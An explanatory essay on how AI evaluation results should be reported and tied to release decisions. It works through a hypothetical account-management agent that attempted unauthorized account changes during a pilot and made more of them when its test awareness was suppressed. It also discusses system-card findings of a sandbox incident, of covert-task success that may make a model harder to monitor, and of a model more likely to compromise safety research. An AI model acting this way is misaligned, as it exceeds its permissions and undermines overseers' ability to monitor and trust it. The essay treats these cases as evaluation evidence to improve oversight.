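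An inconclusive result is a reason to consider gathering more evidence. *Deployment-complete benchmarking* (2026) tested this approach on materials, using a benchmark of one property to decide whether each material had a second property. Relying on the benchmark alone led to wrong decisions on 20.3% of materials. Measuring the second property whenever the benchmark was inconclusive cut this to 0.128%. But the benchmark was conclusive in only 2.46% of cases, so nearly every material needed the extra measurement. Measuring was still worthwhile as long as each measurement cost less than about a fifth of the cost of a wrong decision. A release team can compare the cost of a longer pilot with the cost of a bad release in the same way.

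Reports should state how strong each internals finding is. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026) separates results that can support a release from weaker ones that may "inform but not ground" the choice and should lead to further checks. Most internals findings currently belong in the weaker group, and stating this is more informative than calling them "suggestive".

### Decision impact

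A team can apply Orgad and colleagues' standard, whether research leads to better decisions, to every result in its report. The decision impact of a result is what the team would have decided without it, and what different result would have changed the decision. For the account agent, where the company kept the approval step and extended the pilot, it looks like this:

| Evidence | Decision without it | What would have changed the decision |
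|---|---|---|
| No unauthorized changes in 3,000 tests | No pilot on real accounts | One severe failure, which would have vetoed the release |
| Two unauthorized changes in 500 runs with test awareness suppressed, none in 500 control runs | The same | Probably nothing, unless the company planned to give the agent new permissions |
| Three confirmed attempts in 20,000 pilot sessions | Run a first pilot | Five confirmed attempts, which would have put the whole range above the 17 a month at which the approval step pays for itself, or one severe failure |
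| The monitor's recall of 80% | The same | Recall below about 37%, which would also have put the whole range above 17 |

The company would have kept the approval step even if reviewers had confirmed no attempts in the pilot, because the true number could still have been as high as 38 a month. The company would have needed about 45,000 sessions without a confirmed attempt to justify dropping the step, and the pilot had only 20,000 sessions. It could have calculated this before the pilot started.

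Anthropic uses similar reasoning to decide which tests to run. For some models that don't advance the frontier of AI capabilities, it may skip expensive studies, such as trials of how much a model helps people with dangerous tasks, because the results probably wouldn't change its risk assessment. This is sensible, but skipping a test removes a chance to find out that the prediction was wrong, and the team making the prediction also saves money by skipping the test. The report should therefore list the test as not evaluated and give the reason.

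Decision impact can also mislead when two results support the same claim. If either would have been enough, removing only one doesn't change the decision, so both appear to have no impact. The team should also ask what it would have decided with neither result. As with the choice of metrics, it helps to write down the answers before the results arrive.

### The same result, reported two ways

The company's report on the account agent could be this short:

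> We tested agent version 2.3 with its production prompt and tools, and with separate approval for every account change. In 20,000 real sessions, reviewers confirmed three attempted unauthorized changes. Our monitor catches about 80% of planted attempts, so we expect 38 attempts a month at full volume (95% interval: 8 to 110). The interval doesn't include error in the 80% figure or approvals the agent may have invented. We found no severe failures, but there could be up to 38 a month at full volume. The agent passed 3,000 simulated tests. When we suppressed its test awareness, it made two unauthorized changes in 500 runs, compared with none in 500 control runs. This evidence is weak and didn't affect our decision. We will keep the approval step and run 60,000 more sessions. The head of support objects that approvers will get careless as volume grows. We will release the agent to everyone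 with the approval step if the whole interval is above 17 attempts a month and the step still stops about 90% of them. We will drop the step if the whole interval is below 17. We will stop the pilot after one severe failure, and run new tests after any change to the model, prompt or tools.

A shorter report, "Passed: no unauthorized changes in 3,000 tests," would also be true, but a manager who read only that might drop the approval step to save $30,000 a month. At the estimated 38 attempts, dropping it would cost the company about $67,500 a month in repairs and compensation. The shorter report also leaves out that the agent attempted unauthorized changes in real use, and that a new system prompt would make the result out of date.

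### Labels and summaries in Anthropic's cards

Anthropic's September card explains well why its test of online influence campaigns was inconclusive. The version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards had median scores of 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32 in two scenarios, with eight runs in each. More runs wouldn't have helped, because the scores were near the maximum and simulated targets can't show whether real people would come to trust the model. Neither of the reasons in *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* quite covers this, so a report also needs a way to say that a test measured the wrong thing.

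However, Anthropic doesn't say what it would have done if it had concluded that the model crossed the threshold. It reports that the fully trained model refused these tasks, which suggests that the verdict made little difference to the release, but readers have to infer this.

Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1's control over its written reasoning and its success at covert tasks as "weak evidence" that the model may be harder to monitor. It doesn't define "weak", so readers could disagree about whether the evidence justifies more monitoring. It would help to say what would count as stronger evidence, such as a fall in the share of planted cases that the monitor catches.

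The card is better at showing disagreement. Two chemistry experts rated the model's help with dangerous scenarios as comparable to a knowledgeable expert's, while a third gave it 0 on a scale from 0 to 4, a difference that an average would have hidden.

It also includes a statement from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, about how far the model could automate AI research. METR says it had ten business days of access to the model with visible reasoning, scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic employee. It adds that it used one source it can't disclose and that it wasn't checking whether the model met Anthropic's thresholds. These details show readers that the conclusions are METR's own but that much of the evidence came from Anthropic.

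Summaries can be unreliable. The September summary attributes the sandbox incident to Mythos 5.1, but the detailed account attributes it to Fable 5.1, so a reader can't be sure from the summary which configuration was involved.

The June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had a more serious mismatch. Its summary gave the alignment risk as "low", but the detailed section gave it as "very low". Anthropic corrected the summary on June 25, 16 days after publication, and recorded the correction in a public changelog. The changelog is good practice, but nobody could have worked out from the evidence alone which label Anthropic meant. A numerical estimate with an interval would have been easier to check.

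The same changelog corrects the description of a test called BenchCAD. Anthropic had described a grading change that wasn't yet in place when it produced the published scores. Readers comparing those scores with another developer's could have been comparing results graded in different ways.

### A review by another Claude model

For the September card, Anthropic had Mythos 5 compare a near-final draft of the alignment section with the company's internal discussions, and published its review. Mythos 5 had access to many internal Slack channels and could direct other agents. It described the draft as "accurate and unusually candid" and found that the figures it spot-checked matched the underlying data. Its criticisms were about what Anthropic had left out.

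One omission was a borderline audit result on a sensitive type of content. Anthropic replied that the result was within noise. That isn't a very good reason on its own to leave it out, because the card reports other differences within the margin of error, such as a factual accuracy score slightly below Mythos 5's. But Anthropic can't discuss every small change in such a broad audit.

The review has little independence. Anthropic trained Mythos 5, wrote its instructions for the review and chose what it could read. Mythos 5 had also helped run the audit it was reviewing. Simple favoritism is probably a smaller problem, since Mythos 5 showed no clear leniency toward Claude's work in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic also describes only one review, and Mythos 5 might raise different criticisms if run again.

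According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), even the best outside assessments lack features that are standard in more established industries, such as independent auditors who draw extensively on non-public information. Mythos 5 had access to such information for its review but was not independent. Its review is therefore reasonable evidence that the card matches what Anthropic's staff believed, but weak evidence that they were right, because a mistake that everyone shared would appear in both the card and the internal discussions. An outside auditor with the same access could check whether the card matches the staff's beliefs and whether those beliefs are right.

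*Frontier AI Auditing* also proposes standard assurance levels that would specify which conclusions different audits can and can't support. By that logic, a review like this one should be labeled as a check of the reporting, not of the model.

### What reports leave out

Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* summarizes a Norwegian research center's review of the June card. The reviewers compared the card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google. They found that outsiders can't reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results, because these depend on internal software, very large computing budgets or configurations that aren't publicly available. OpenAI and Google have similar problems, and Anthropic provides more information than either about how its models compare with competitors'.

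Simula's sharpest criticism is that Anthropic reported worsening safety results quietly, beneath a reassuring headline. For example, the UK AI Security Institute had found Mythos 5 about seven times as likely as older models to compromise safety research. The criticism is fair for this result, which the card's executive summary omits, but less fair for the model's poorer handling of self-harm, which the summary mentions. Simula's own article gives the sevenfold increase without the underlying rates. Those rates are important because a rise from 0.1% to 0.7% would call for a different response from a rise from 10% to 70%.

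Larger surveys have found more basic gaps. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) propose that every evaluation report should state its justifications, assumptions and limitations. It should also say who did the evaluation, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, whether they had conflicts of interest, and who reviewed the work. They scored 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 on these nine items, and the average was 0.86 on a scale from 0 (no information) to 2 (full information).

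Only 7 of the 20 reports specified the evaluators' access and resources, and only 3 gave details such as how the evaluators were selected or whether they had conflicts of interest. None listed obsolescence criteria, the changes that would make the results out of date. Staufer and colleagues scored what the reports disclosed, not the quality of the evaluations, so a careful evaluation could score badly. But someone reading that report couldn't tell that the evaluation was careful. Their nine items would improve most reports, but they don't include the release decision.

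Forms like this take time to fill in, and developers have often ignored them. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces a system that collects published information automatically. It covers about 102,000 results from 5,816 models. At least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as temperature or maximum output length, was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. The documentation for a typical benchmark was only 10.7% complete.

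Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs. Where several organizations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the system's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Some of these differences could be due to chance, because the threshold ignores sampling error. If two organizations each tested a model with a true score of 80% on a different set of 100 questions, their results would differ by more than five percentage points about a third of the time. A reader who knew the sample sizes could work out which disagreements need an explanation.

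Reuel and colleagues offer a full technical version and a plain-language version of each record. In the plain version, a missing setting becomes a sentence explaining that nobody documented how the model was prompted. This is a good way to report uncertainty to managers, who may not know why a missing temperature setting matters. But automatic collection can recover only what someone has published, so it can't supply a reviewer's dissent or the triggers for withdrawing a system.

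Safety claims seem especially poorly supported. Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* rated 412 claims from 68 model cards and 24 evaluation reports. Overall, 38.1% were well supported, compared with 26.3% of the safety claims.

### Evidence that only looks relevant

Adding internals evidence can make a report look better supported than it is. Yoo (2026) tested this in *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML. A small language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, wrote 600 reports, ten on each of 60 passages from AI laws and policies. For each passage, only the accompanying evidence changed. Some of it came from the internals of another small model, Gemma 2 2B, and included SAE features and steering results.

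In a shuffled control, the internals evidence had the usual format but belonged to a different passage. The model writing the reports wasn't told about this. Human reviewers scored 240 of the reports from 1 to 5, using reference answers written in advance:

| Evidence supplied with the passage | Correctness | Grounding in the passage | Usefulness | Misuse of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes on the passage | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
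| Internals evidence | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Both | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
| Internals evidence from another passage | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

Reports written from internals evidence alone were worse than those written from notes alone. Combining the two made the reports slightly more useful, but this may be because the model had about seven times as many items of evidence as with notes alone. Reports cited almost as many items on average with the wrong internals evidence (9.65) as with the right evidence (10.13), so the number of citations was not a good guide to quality.

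In the shuffled control, 39 of the 60 reports scored at least 4 for both correctness and misuse. The model could still read the passage, so it often reached a sound conclusion and then supported it with irrelevant evidence. Only 3 of those 39 reports warned that the evidence was weak.

Yoo didn't test whether such reports would mislead people, and a larger model might have noticed the mismatch. The reviewers gave every report in the shuffled control the worst possible score for misuse, so the problem was clear to people who checked the evidence against the passage. A reader who checks only whether the conclusion is plausible is at greater risk, because official-looking feature labels and layer numbers could reassure them without supporting the conclusion.

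A release team could run the same control on its own report. If a model drafts the section on internals, the team can give the model readings from an unrelated run and see whether the conclusion or the stated confidence changes. If neither changes, the real readings had no effect on the draft, and the team shouldn't cite them as support for the conclusion.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework. They must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires a published safety framework. Both laws require developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Neither law specifically requires confidence intervals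 or an account of what would have changed a release decision.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer. Companies that sign this voluntary code have to explain why they consider a model's risks acceptable, allow a safety margin for uncertainty, and describe foreseeable conditions in which their reasoning would no longer hold. Those conditions resemble the triggers in a good release report. When Staufer and colleagues compared six sets of national and EU rules, only the EU's AI Act, together with a draft of this code, covered all nine of their items.

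But companies send the full report to the EU's AI Office and have to publish at most a summary. Customers deciding whether to rely on a model may therefore never see the conditions that would make its developer reconsider.
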